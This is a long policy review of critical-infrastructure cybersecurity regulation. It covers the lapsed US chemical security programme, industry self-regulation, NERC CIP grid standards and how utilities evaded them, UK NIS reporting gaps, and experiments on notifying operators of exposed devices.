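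The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA, which ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites, check employees' names against the terrorist watch list or require companies to report their chemicals. Two years later Congress had still not restored these powers.

The federal government now clearly knows less about security at chemical sites. Before the lapse, CISA did about 160 inspections a month and found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. It no longer learns about such gaps unless a company invites it in, for example through ChemLock, its free voluntary service for chemical sites. It also can't tell which sites have acquired dangerous chemicals since the lapse, so its list of high-risk sites becomes less accurate every year.

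Companies may also hesitate to volunteer information because in January 2024 attackers broke into the CISA system that held plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence of theft, but it warned companies that the intruders might have seen their data.

There are no public data on whether the plants have become less secure. Inspections were the main source of such data, and they ended with the mandate. Fences and separated networks should last for years without a legal requirement, but measures that need repeated effort, such as testing alarms or cancelling the logins of people who leave, are more likely to lapse. The absence of a major attack would show little about security, because such attacks were also very rare under the mandate.

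It isn't clear how much the mandate had improved plants' cybersecurity. GAO reported in 2018 that the department was not measuring how much its inspections reduced plants' vulnerability. In 2020, GAO found that the cybersecurity guidance for plants was more than ten years old. If Congress revives the mandate, inspectors could compare each returning site with its last inspection before July 2023. The results would be the first direct evidence of what happens to security when a rule disappears.

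### The industry's own code

Many chemical companies still have to follow Responsible Care, a code on pollution and safety, because their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, requires it of members. The association adopted the code in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Since 2002, the code has also required members to assess their sites' security weaknesses and deal with them.

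In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the code's effect on pollution by comparing members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They measured pollution by the toxic releases that plants must report to EPA, weighted by how harmful each chemical is, and adjusted for plant size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

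The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than their competitors, the opposite of the pattern among water utilities that ask for a security assessment. A heavy polluter may have more to gain from a good reputation, and at the time the code had no explicit penalty for members that ignored it. Membership can attract the companies least inclined to do the work if it improves their reputation even when they don't do it.

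Dirtier companies might also differ in ways that affect how fast they can improve. To address this problem, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's 2013 study, covering 1988 to 2001, used factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. If those factors did affect pollution in some other way, the estimates would be wrong. The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the code, which supports King and Lenox's conclusion.

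In a companion study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while legal pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company may therefore want to learn safety methods from other members even if nobody checks that it uses them.

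Both datasets end before the association began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, so they describe a code that relied on members to report their own compliance. Nobody has published a similar test of the security code. If cost drives adoption, the security code should do more against ransomware, which stops the company's own production, than against the theft of chemicals that someone could use to attack other people.

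## What do mandatory rules fail to change?

Mandatory rules can make operators spend money on security, hire people and keep records. They do much less to change how operators handle work that auditors don't check or equipment that the rules don't cover. The best-studied case is NERC CIP, the power grid standards, which became mandatory in 2008. Most practitioners interviewed by researchers think the standards made the grid more secure, but many also describe utilities that removed modern equipment, or took engineers off maintaining it, because of the rules.

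### From first draft to fine

There are 14 CIP standards. CIP-002 determines which equipment the rest apply to, and the others cover matters such as remote access, staff training, software updates and recovery after an attack.

Industry volunteers draft the standards and companies vote on them. In 2009 McClelland described the other steps to Congress. NERC first publishes a formal request for a standard and collects comments, then asks for comments again on the draft. If opponents support their "no" votes with specific objections, NERC holds a second ballot. NERC's board must then approve the text before FERC decides whether it is just, reasonable and in the public interest.

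Regional organisations audit utilities on NERC's behalf by reading their records, visiting their sites and interviewing their staff. To be "auditably compliant" with the first version, a utility needed 12 months of documents and logs showing that it met each requirement. NERC can fine a utility that does not comply, although the utility may ask for a hearing and FERC can review the penalty. In 2014 the maximum fine was $1 million a day for each violation.

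McClelland pointed out that the standards left out Alaska and Hawaii, and that the exemption for local distribution covered nearly all the grid equipment in some large cities, such as New York.

### Utilities that found nothing critical

The first version let each utility decide which of its facilities were "critical assets". Only the computers supporting those assets had to meet the other standards. If a utility wrote a method for identifying critical assets, applied it, and found none, it had almost nothing more to do.

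NERC surveyed companies in December 2008, and 31% of those that responded had identified at least one critical asset. The figure was 29% among owners and operators of generators and about 63% among transmission owners.

The other 69% were not necessarily dodging the rules, since many may have been small companies, and losing a small generator would not endanger the wider grid. But more than a third of the transmission owners also named nothing, and nobody outside those companies could say whether they were right. NERC wrote to the industry in April 2009 to express concern. FERC had already told NERC to have someone with a wider view of the grid check the utilities' choices.

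FERC approved version 5 of the standards on 22 November 2013, according to *Regulating Cybersecurity* (Ellis, 2014). Version 5 replaced the utilities' own judgement with fixed "bright-line" criteria. The most important control centres are "high impact". Generating plants of 1,500 megawatts or more and transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more are "medium impact". The remaining equipment on the high-voltage grid is mostly "low impact" and has much lighter requirements. The criteria made the rules harder to sidestep, according to *NERC CIP Compliance in Plain English*, a guide by the security vendor Insane Cyber.

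An article in Power Magazine noted that attackers don't have to respect the criteria. Ten 200-megawatt plants have more combined capacity than one 1,500-megawatt plant, and they may all run the same vulnerable software. But none would qualify as medium impact based on its size.

Fixed criteria also gave the companies that help write the standards a greater stake in their wording. One member of the drafting teams told researchers that some people from small utilities came "just to make sure that lows do not get included in a standard". Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that such self-regulation worked when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the grid, but that NERC can no longer assume that utilities' interests match the public's. Their argument is about reliability in general, but it applies at least as well to security, where the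 companies that would pay for a measure get only part of the benefit.

### More staff, more money, more paperwork

Two interview studies describe what the standards changed inside utilities. Ladendorff's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards* (2014), is based on interviews with 13 people who had put the standards into practice. Seven worked for power companies or other bodies on NERC's register, and the other six were mostly consultants. For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 American auditors, consultants, drafters and utility staff between May and July 2024. They had worked with the standards for 15 years on average.

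Seven of Ladendorff's 13 participants thought the standards had made the grid more reliable, four thought they had made it less reliable, one thought the good and bad effects cancelled out, and one did not know. All 22 people in the later study said the standards were important and gave the sector a baseline of security. Neither study measured security itself. Both relied on people who had built careers around the standards, and consultants in particular earn money from them.

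Ladendorff's participants did describe specific gains. They said fewer people had worked on cybersecurity before the standards, and one company had since put more than 50 people on its compliance programme. Another participant recalled that office and control networks had been largely mixed 10 to 15 years earlier, and credited the standards with separating them. Companies also used the threat of fines to persuade chief executives to pay for security. Some of this might have happened anyway, since one participant said their company had been improving its defences because attacks were increasing.

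Complying with the rules also took a lot of paperwork. All 22 people interviewed by Sahin and colleagues said preparing for audits took extensive time, and one knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence. Sixteen said some utilities took staff off operations and maintenance to prepare. Ten thought the effort outweighed the security benefit. A decade earlier, six of Ladendorff's participants had seen companies move specialists from maintaining equipment to writing documents about it. One large company had put its whole control-system security team on compliance for about 18 months.

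Some of the burden comes from requiring perfection. Utilities have to check for new security updates at least every 35 days. If a utility checked 1,000 devices separately, it would make about 10,000 checks a year, and even a 99.9% success rate would leave about ten violations. Fourteen of the 22 participants described this zero tolerance as a problem. Several wanted auditors to judge a utility's security as a whole instead of treating every missed update as a violation.

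Fines can also discourage utilities from looking for weaknesses. One of Ladendorff's participants described a compliance department that cancelled a security exercise because it might reveal a weakness that the company would have to report. Another said that "the fear of audit greatly exceeds the fear of a cyber compromise". Other companies treated fines as an ordinary cost, and risked a likely fine of $1.5 million if compliance would cost $2.5 million. In the later study, 17 participants considered fines essential, and 12 thought they did not deter enough.

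### The case for the audits

Defenders of the standards can answer part of this criticism, because auditors need some of the paperwork to check compliance. Without records, auditors would have to trust what a utility told them, and the Pentagon's experience with contractors who scored themselves suggests they shouldn't. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues argue that regular audits impose working habits that voluntary standards alone do not, even where the technical measures are the same.

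Detailed rules also have supporters. Eight of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said utilities and auditors need exact wording to understand a requirement the same way. Seven said small utilities want step-by-step instructions because they lack the staff to develop their own solutions, while large ones would rather choose their own methods. Newer CIP standards set outcomes, as the 2022 pipeline directive does, and 14 participants said this can be hard for utilities. Sahin and colleagues suggest that regulators set the outcome and publish optional steps for meeting it, which would suit both small and large utilities.

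Audit results give the defenders some support. FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most of the procedures its staff examined that year met the requirements. A summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, says some potential violations and security risks remained. But the staff audited only "several" companies, and the audits were not public. The audits also measured compliance, which critics say has displaced security.

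CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience* describes a study of this dispute funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The researchers, who included Aaron Clark-Ginsberg of Stanford and Rebecca Slayton of Cornell, sought the views of engineers, compliance officers and regulators. According to CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary of a talk by Clark-Ginsberg, they concluded that the standards had reduced many but not all cybersecurity risks and "at times may have worsened them". Ladendorff's interviews suggest how both could happen at the same utility, which might put a firewall around its control centre and also move the engineer who maintained the equipment to a desk job.

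In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg use the CIP standards to argue that the regulatory process helps to create expertise. Critics of the industry's role in writing the rules often assume that the industry already has this expertise and uses it to bend the rules in its favour. If Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, the years of drafting and arguing with auditors also trained people in grid security, a benefit that violation counts would not show.

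### Unplugging equipment to escape the rules

Seven of Ladendorff's 13 participants described companies removing or changing equipment so that the standards would not apply to it, more than described any other effect except improved reliability. Companies usually did this by changing how devices communicated. The early standards could cover equipment if its remote connection used a routable protocol, which lets data travel between networks, as on the internet. Utilities therefore replaced fibre and network cables with serial lines, which typically connect one device directly to another. Some large utilities removed upgrades they had only recently installed, and others sold assets.

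Whether this made the grid less safe depends on what the connection had been used for. Taking a controller off a network, as CISA urged water utilities to do in July 2026, makes it harder for a remote attacker to reach. A rule that makes connections expensive may therefore reduce risky automation even if nobody intended it to. But a utility that returns to serial lines may lose the ability to monitor the device remotely, and may be stuck with old equipment that lacks newer protections. One participant said some modern systems could not work properly without the connections that utilities were avoiding.

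Ladendorff's interviews took place before the fixed criteria of version 5 came into force, so they can't show how common avoidance is now. They do show that utilities responded to the boundaries of the rules as well as to the danger. Evaluations of a mandate should count the equipment that left its scope, because the remaining equipment could comply perfectly while a smaller share of the grid was protected.

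### Forty-three months and a few days

A government agency can publish an advisory within days of discovering a threat, whereas the Office of Senator Markey counted 43 months for version 5.

FERC can order NERC to produce a standard faster, for example within 60 days, and NERC's own rules allow for an urgent standard in the same time. McClelland doubted that NERC could meet such a deadline, and said that a national security threat might call for action within hours or days. Because FERC can't amend a standard, a weak one would leave the grid exposed whether FERC approved or rejected it.

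A long consultation gives people time to notice a rule's harmful side effects. One drafter told Sahin and colleagues about "black start" generators, small units that can start without power from the grid and help to restore it after a blackout. The cost of meeting the full standards might force these generators to close, and the next blackout could last longer. By contrast, NERC developed CIP-015, a standard on detecting intruders inside networks, in about a year after FERC ordered it. A participant who had worked as an auditor and a drafter feared that people had not understood how much it would demand of utilities.

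The delay does most harm when a rule is very specific. Under CIP-007, passwords must have at least eight characters and include at least three types of character. Security experts now prefer long passphrases, but one made only of lower-case words would break the rule. An advisory with the same outdated advice would do less damage, because a utility could ignore it.

The grid's rules are slow because of how Congress designed them, not because all mandates are slow. The TSA could act quickly after the Colonial attack because it did not need the industry's votes. But it had to rewrite its second pipeline directive when practical problems emerged, whereas NERC tries to find such problems before a rule takes effect.

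NERC is now reviewing the whole set of CIP standards. In July 2025 it surveyed the industry for a plan to keep them effective as risks change (NERC, *2025 Emerging Security Risks and CIP Standards Roadmap*, 2025). In the resulting roadmap, NERC (2026) still calls the standards the backbone of mandatory grid security, but stresses how fast the sector's operating environment has changed.

### What British operators have to report

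Rules can also leave governments unaware of what is happening. The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 require operators of essential services to manage security risks and report incidents that have "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service. Each sector's regulator sets the threshold for reporting. The government's reviews in 2020 and 2022 were broadly positive, but they drew largely on surveys of the regulated organisations.

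For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent 22 freedom of information requests to find out what operators had reported in 2024. Most went to the sector regulators because the intelligence agency that collects the national figures is exempt from freedom of information law.

| Sector or area | Reports in 2024 | Cybersecurity incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
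| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England and Wales | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 103 | 30 |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, dealt with 89 incidents it classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that operators may not have reported about two thirds of serious incidents under the Regulations. This is plausible but uncertain, because the NCSC also helps organisations that the Regulations don't cover and rates incidents on a different scale. The 30 reports also cover fewer than 30 separate incidents. Five came from Scottish health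 boards affected by a breach at the same supplier, and none of the eight from Northern Ireland concerned a direct attack on the reporting organisation.

Energy companies may really have had no serious incidents in 2024. They may also have had intruders who stole plans or explored a control network without interrupting supply. Such intrusions would not necessarily have met the reporting threshold. Water companies in England sent their regulator five more reports that fell below the threshold, and all five concerned cybersecurity. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence about the attackers or the companies' defences.

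Some required reports also arrived late. The Scottish Government disclosed that it received 20 reports in 2024, 11 of them more than 72 hours after the incident. Some of those 11 may have been on time, because the Regulations' 72-hour limit starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

The bill the UK government introduced in November 2025 would extend the Regulations to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and critical suppliers. It would require operators to give a first warning within 24 hours and widen the definition of "incident" to include events that are merely capable of doing harm. This would close part of the gap, but American utilities have had trouble with a similarly broad duty to report "attempts to compromise" their systems. Everyone Sahin and colleagues interviewed found it unclear what counts as an attempt. One said there were hundreds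 or thousands of attempts a day, so a utility could report "a bunch of noises" or nothing. Eight said utilities hesitate to report because they don't trust the agencies or know what will happen after they report.

### NIS2 is too new to judge

The EU replaced its own version of these rules with the NIS2 directive, which covers more sectors and carries heavier penalties. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. The evidence so far covers preparation for the directive.

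Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, worked with one large European manufacturer to turn the directive into measures. They listed the provisions that might affect the company, compared them with its existing practices, and wrote guides on the most important gaps, such as the security of suppliers. They found that the legal text was hard to translate into technical steps, and that so many frameworks from other bodies overlapped that it was difficult to know which to follow. They reported no data on whether the company became more secure. A company that lets researchers into its planning is also probably more committed than most.

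The Croatian integrators disagreed over whether NIS2 would make plant owners invest or do the minimum. An owner who can't tell what the law requires may settle for documents, and the guides help with this problem. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that several member states are beginning to recognise IEC 62443 as a way to show compliance, which makes the requirements more concrete. An operator could then use the standard's security levels to work out what to buy and test.

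Overlap is also a problem in the United States, where GAO has warned of conflicting, inconsistent and redundant cybersecurity regulations. A company that answers to several regulators may have to prove several times that it has taken the same measure, which adds paperwork without making the company more secure.

### Do regulated sites suffer less?

In a 2025 survey of people who work in industrial security by the SANS Institute, an American security training company, regulated sites reported about as many incidents as unregulated ones, but about 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. This suggests that rules limit the damage even if they don't keep attackers out.

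Regulated and unregulated sites could report the same number of incidents even if regulated sites had fewer intrusions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 regulated sites had an intruder and 80% of those sites detected it, while 320 of 1,000 unregulated sites had one and half detected it. Both groups would report 160 incidents. This is plausible because rules such as CIP require monitoring, so a regulated site is more likely to notice an intruder.

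Losses are harder to overlook, so they may be the better measure, but regulated and unregulated sites also differ in other ways. Power companies are more likely than factories to be regulated, and they have long planned for equipment failures unrelated to attacks. A factory that an attack stops for a day loses a day's production, while a power company may be able to supply its customers from another plant. Regulated sites could therefore lose less money even if the rules did nothing. Survey respondents also choose to take part, and they may not know exactly what an incident cost.

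The fixed CIP criteria allow a fairer comparison. A plant of 1,450 megawatts and one of 1,550 face similar attackers and use similar equipment, but only the larger one is rated medium impact. Since the smaller plant still has to meet the low-impact requirements, comparing them would show the effect of strict rules over light ones, not the effect of having rules at all. There are too few plants near the threshold, and too few serious attacks, to learn much from comparing incidents. Inspectors could instead run the same tests at plants on both sides, such as how long updates take and whether former employees can still log in. They could test both the equipment that CIP auditors normally examine and the equipment they don't.

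## What moves an operator from reading guidance to acting on it?

Operators act most reliably when somebody tells them about a specific fault in their own equipment. The evidence for this is the strongest because researchers have sent such notices to randomly chosen operators and compared their responses with those of operators that received nothing. Pressure from a regulator ranks next. The evidence is weaker for free technical help, money and attacks on similar companies.

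| Driver | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about the operator's own device | Randomised experiments | Most tested easy repairs to websites or networks |
| Pressure from a regulator | Comparisons of companies under more and less supervision | Those companies differ in other ways |
| Free technical help | Before-and-after figures | Only companies that asked for help |
| Attack on a similar company | Interviews and timing | New rules and publicity often arrive at the same time |
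| Money | Grants and tax credits in other fields | Almost no data on security |

This ranking is by strength of evidence, and a ranking by size of effect may be different. An attack on the next town's water utility may influence operators more than any letter, but researchers can't assign attacks at random, so that effect is harder to measure.

### Sectors and managers

The US government relies on partnerships with infrastructure companies, and these have worked better in some sectors than in others. Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, looked for the reasons in public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. They found that the main predictors of success were regulatory pressure and the nature of the cyber threat to a company's own operations. The kind of competition within an industry also made a difference.

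Operators seem more likely to act on guidance when they expect to suffer the harm themselves and when the measures are enforceable. The chemical industry's voluntary code fits the first condition, since it seems to have reduced accidents at members' own plants but not pollution. Small water utilities often lack both conditions, since some managers think nobody would attack them and most security measures are voluntary. But the two are hard to separate, because operators such as power companies face both enforceable standards and attacks that could stop their supply.

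In a follow-up article, *Integration of Effort*, Atkins and Lawson (2022) argued that the interests of government and owners only partly align, so the state has to act. They also noted that threats change quickly and that companies and agencies each have only some of the necessary information and tools. This is one reason to be careful with detailed orders.

Someone at each company has to choose which guidance to follow, and there are hundreds of methods for assessing cyber risk alone. For a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Selecting Cybersecurity Risk Identification and Assessment Approaches for Critical Infrastructure*, Janzen (2025) interviewed 22 cybersecurity managers and surveyed 216 across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Most used several methods at once, often combining those of NIST or ISO, the international standards body, with more specialised ones such as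 NERC CIP. Many had also built their own. Consultants were central to developing and choosing the methods, and often carried them out. Managers' choices also varied with whether their organisation had to meet cyber insurance requirements.

An agency that wants companies to adopt a new measure might therefore do well to persuade their consultants first. That wouldn't help a utility that can't afford a consultant. Everyone in Janzen's study was a cybersecurity manager, a job that doesn't exist at most small water systems. The study also examined which methods managers chose, so it doesn't show whether they made any pump or controller safer.

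### Experiments with letters and emails

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,359 operators whose German websites exposed files that should have been private, such as database backups or technical details of the server. In June 2018 the researchers randomly assigned operators to receive a letter, an email or nothing. Half of the messages were also meant to describe how an attacker could use the exposed files. The researchers then scanned the sites every night for a month.

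| Group | Operators | Fixed every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 287 | 64% |
| Letter describing attacks | 213 | 52% |
| Email | 275 | 39% |
| Email describing attacks | 280 | 40% |
| No notice | 304 | 4% |

Operators were randomly assigned to receive a notice, so differences in how careful they were can't explain a gap this large. The letters were also cheap. Sending 500 cost about €400 and took around five hours of printing and filling envelopes, plus the time the researchers spent looking up every address by hand.

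Describing the attacks made almost no difference in emails and seemed to make letters less effective. Maass and colleagues speculated that recipients may have felt the sender was trying to frighten them, as a scammer would. If so, the long accounts of attackers' methods in many government advisories may not persuade managers to act, although security specialists need them for other purposes.

The 64% is probably close to the best a letter can achieve, because most of these operators only had to delete a file, which is much easier than closing a remote connection to an unstaffed pumping station.

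Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested emails on harder problems, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet. They notified thousands of organisations, and emailing full details directly to the network's listed contact worked best. After two weeks, these contacts were about three times as likely as an unnotified group to have secured at least one control system. Even so, most did nothing, and many of those that acted secured only some of their systems.

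The effect also faded within days. Most contacts that fixed anything did so almost immediately. By the fifth day, notified contacts were fixing one of the other problems, a firewall error, no faster than the unnotified group, though work on the control systems continued for about ten days. A month later the researchers sent another email to half of the contacts that had not acted. It made no difference, probably because these contacts were the wrong people, had decided against a repair or could not make one.

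Warnings sent through an intermediary may never arrive. Li and colleagues also asked US-CERT, the government response team whose work CISA later took over, to pass on some of the warnings. The organisations those warnings were meant for did no better than organisations that received no notice, and the researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded anything.

Other researchers had more success with national response teams. In campaigns to fix a flaw that lets outsiders change internet address records, they contacted 168 national teams and linked to statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports that owners fixed about 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers over three campaigns. The comparison may have helped, but the researchers introduced it in the same round that they contacted many more teams, so its effect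 can't be separated from the effect of the wider outreach.

### Phone calls about dams and solar plants

The closest test on physical infrastructure comes from Japan. *Exposed Infrastructures* (Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues, 2022) found 890 internet-exposed devices that operators use to monitor or control remote sites such as dams, solar plants and buildings. At least 61% of the devices had security weaknesses. The researchers set aside 359 devices at less important sites and identified the operators of 352 of the other 531. With government support, they telephoned 160 operators about 317 devices.

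Follow-up scans found that the number of visible devices had fallen by 58% where the callers had spoken to the person in charge of the device, by 23% where they had reached the organisation but not that person, and by 13% where they had not called the operator.

The difference between 58% and 13% overstates the effect of a call, because devices were not assigned to the groups at random. The devices without calls were at less important sites or had unknown operators. An organisation where somebody takes responsibility for a device is also more likely to look after it. A fairer comparison includes every device the calls concerned, whoever answered. On that basis, the average fall was about 46%, 33 points more than without a call.

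Another weakness of the scans was that they tracked each device by the site name on its login page, and removing that name was one of the recommended measures. After the calls, operators removed the name from 46 devices and restricted who could connect to 26. Some devices therefore dropped out of the count when they had become harder to find but no harder to break into.

Operators' willingness to act depended heavily on cost and inconvenience. The callers reached the responsible staff at 93 operators. Of these, 29 changed weak passwords, and only ten refused or said they couldn't. Restricting connections can require a firewall or a private network, and only 11 operators did it, while another 12 planned to. Forty refused or said they couldn't, including 18 that needed the existing set-up for their work and 12 that saw no need because nothing bad had happened. Similarly, CISA's volunteers fixed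 many known flaws but left nearly all of their risky services running.

Operators' reports of what they had done were unusually accurate. The scans confirmed 45 of the 46 cases in which operators said they had restricted connections or removed the site's name, but only 18 of the 35 plans they reported. American defence contractors' scores for their own security were much less reliable. Perhaps the Japanese operators were more honest because they knew the callers could see their devices, but they were also answering a simpler question than the contractors, who had to score themselves against 110 requirements.

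The calls took a lot of work. The Japanese team had two full-time members, one half-time and one part-time, and it called one operator 21 times. Censys counted 2,945 exposed Rockwell controllers in July 2026, about nine times as many devices as the team called about. Nine teams of that size would have fewer than 40 people, so making the calls looks feasible. Finding out whom to call would be harder, because many of these controllers are behind cellular modems that don't display the owner's name. Mobile phone companies would probably have to help.

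### Inspectors and threats

A notice can prompt a utility to change a password, but it won't lead it to fund security for the next ten years. Regulators have more influence over that funding, even where no rule requires a particular measure.

In a 2010 article, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a company's promise to police itself improves compliance rather than being merely symbolic. Companies were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that makes a promise to avoid punishment may have little reason to keep it once the threat has passed.

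The study concerned air pollution, and companies chose whether to make the promise, so its findings may not apply exactly to cybersecurity. But it suggests that a regulator gains more from regular inspections than from warnings. EPA has mostly had to rely on warnings since it gave up its attempt to use state inspectors. A water manager who saw that attempt fail would have little reason to expect an inspector to ask about voluntary measures.

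CISA's repair deadlines are binding on federal agencies but only advice for everyone else, and the agencies have a better record of meeting them. This is consistent with the pollution study, though it may have other causes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 discussion among 12 people from six US agencies about the security of software the government buys. Under the heading "No Carrots and Few Sticks", it says participants did not know how to promote safer development without regulation. At earlier meetings with industry, attendees had said that companies do only the minimum even when there are requirements.

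### Technical help and other companies' misfortunes

The figures on free help, such as EPA's assessments and CISA's scanning service, look good but come from organisations that asked for it. On who should provide the help, Atkins and Lawson offer some evidence that agencies build better partnerships when they have cyber expertise, resources to help companies and a long relationship with the sector. Companies and officials also need a high level of trust, which often starts with personal relationships and grows through repeated contact.

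Practitioners most readily mention a serious incident as what moves operators to act. Participants in Hamer and colleagues' discussion said people tend to care only after an attacker has got in. The 12 Japanese operators who refused to restrict connections because they had suffered no damage seem to confirm this. But both cases concern an organisation's own experience, and a peer's may have much less effect. Some water systems, for example, still had default passwords months after the Unitronics attacks.

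The response of pipeline operators can't settle the question, because binding directives followed the Colonial attack within weeks. Internet scans could provide a better test. After an attack on one brand of controller, researchers could check whether its owners take their devices off the internet faster than owners of other brands. This comparison couldn't separate the effect of publicity from that of advisories, but it would account for general trends in security, which would affect both groups.

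### Paying for security

When the White House ordered a voluntary security framework in 2013, it also asked which incentives would persuade companies to adopt it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) compared ten kinds of incentive and put two in the top tier for effectiveness: grants and, for companies whose prices are regulated, permission to recover the cost from customers. Tax incentives and subsidies that reimburse past spending came in the second tier, partly because a company without spare cash can't pay first and claim later. The department found too little evidence to rate priority access to technical help, which is CISA's main offering now.

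Nobody knows how much a company gains from avoiding an attack that may never come, but the cost of a firewall is certain. An incentive that reduces the cost should therefore affect every company, while one that increases the uncertain benefit will affect only some. A fixed grant for reaching a standard also encourages the company to find the cheapest method, because it keeps any money left over. But the government doesn't know each company's costs, and a grant large enough for the most expensive case will overpay others.

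These were predictions, since NIST had not yet written the framework. The department drew on 144 publications, mostly about other fields, as well as a workshop and 45 public comments. Even for research tax credits, which economists have studied for decades, the estimates it cited ranged from about 29 cents to two dollars of benefit per dollar.

Congress later ordered FERC to try cost recovery for cybersecurity, and FERC adopted a rule in April 2023. A utility normally charges customers for an operating expense in the year it occurs and makes no profit on it. Under the rule, it can treat some voluntary security spending as an investment, collect the money over up to five years and earn a return on the balance. If a utility spent $1 million, recovered $200,000 a year and earned 8% on what remained at the start of each year, it would receive $240,000 extra. But it would wait years for money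 it could have collected at once, and if borrowing cost it nearly 8%, little of the $240,000 would be profit.

FERC's final rule left out a more generous bonus it had proposed, which would have raised the utility's permitted rate of profit. The incentive also ends when a measure becomes mandatory. NERC's CIP-015 standard requires much of the network monitoring that FERC listed as eligible, so many larger sites will lose that part of the incentive.

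There appears to be no published evaluation of how many utilities used the rule or whether it changed their spending. Applications to FERC would give a count, but some applicants would have bought the equipment anyway. Small utilities, which have the least money, are also the least likely to hire lawyers to file an application.

### Advice that leaves less to work out

An operator that receives a general advisory still has a lot to do before it can fix anything. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) describes a minimal process for handling flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in OT. The operator has to watch the list, find the manufacturer's advisory for each relevant flaw, and turn the suggested workarounds into a plan for its own site. A utility without security staff is unlikely to do this every week.

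Advice is easier to follow if the sender has already identified the affected system and its problem, and the message gives one action, a date, the person responsible and a way to check the result. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of how researchers report flaws, recommends naming the exact address, the network port and the problem, because recipients said this helped them investigate. For example, a notice could replace "Secure your remote access" with "The controller at this address accepts programming commands from anyone".

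The owner matters because several people can each believe that a fault is someone else's job. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed web hosting companies and found that they often left reported flaws alone because they considered the website's software the customer's responsibility. The same can happen with a modem that a supplier installed at a pumping station. In Japan, staff at 41 of the 160 organisations that received calls said they did not know about the devices, though the callers may sometimes have had the wrong organisation. Some operators couldn't update a device because they had no contract for updates with the company that installed it.

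There is less evidence that asking for a completion date helps. Sasaki and colleagues asked operators when they expected to finish and called again after that day, but did not test this separately from the rest of the call. An operator's own date is probably more realistic than one set by an agency that doesn't know when the plant can stop. But the operator may choose a distant date, as a power company did when it set a ten-year schedule after the Aurora advisory.

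A check can reveal mistakes that the operator would otherwise miss. One Japanese operator said it had already restricted access to its three devices, but the researchers could still see them from the internet. In the German experiment, recipients could scan their own websites through a personal link, and 116 did so after making the repair. Recipients who used the link were much more likely to fix the problem, but they were also the ones who had read and trusted the message, so the link may not have caused the repairs.

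For a water utility, such a notice might read: "Anyone on the internet can reprogram the controller at your north tank. Please ask the company that installed its modem to block outside connections by Friday. Please also tell us who is responsible, and use this page to confirm that the controller is no longer visible." A manager with no security training could forward this to the installer as is.

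The manager would also have to believe the message is real, since an attacker could send a very similar one with a harmful link. Nine of the German recipients telephoned the researchers, even though the letters and emails gave no phone number, and some said they wanted to check that the message was real. A call from a local official whom the manager has already met would remove much of this doubt.

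### The helpers in 2026

CISA has fewer such officials than it had two years ago. Smalley (2026) reported in September, in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, that the agency lost about a third of its staff to cuts and departures in the first year of the current Trump administration. In June, the homeland security secretary promised to refill about 600 jobs and said the agency had about half the people it needed. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Acting director Nick Andersen named regional field workers among the priorities, which fits the evidence on personal contact.

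However, the new advisers may know less about any one sector. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that the agency wanted people with broad knowledge because its resources were limited. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," Andersen said.

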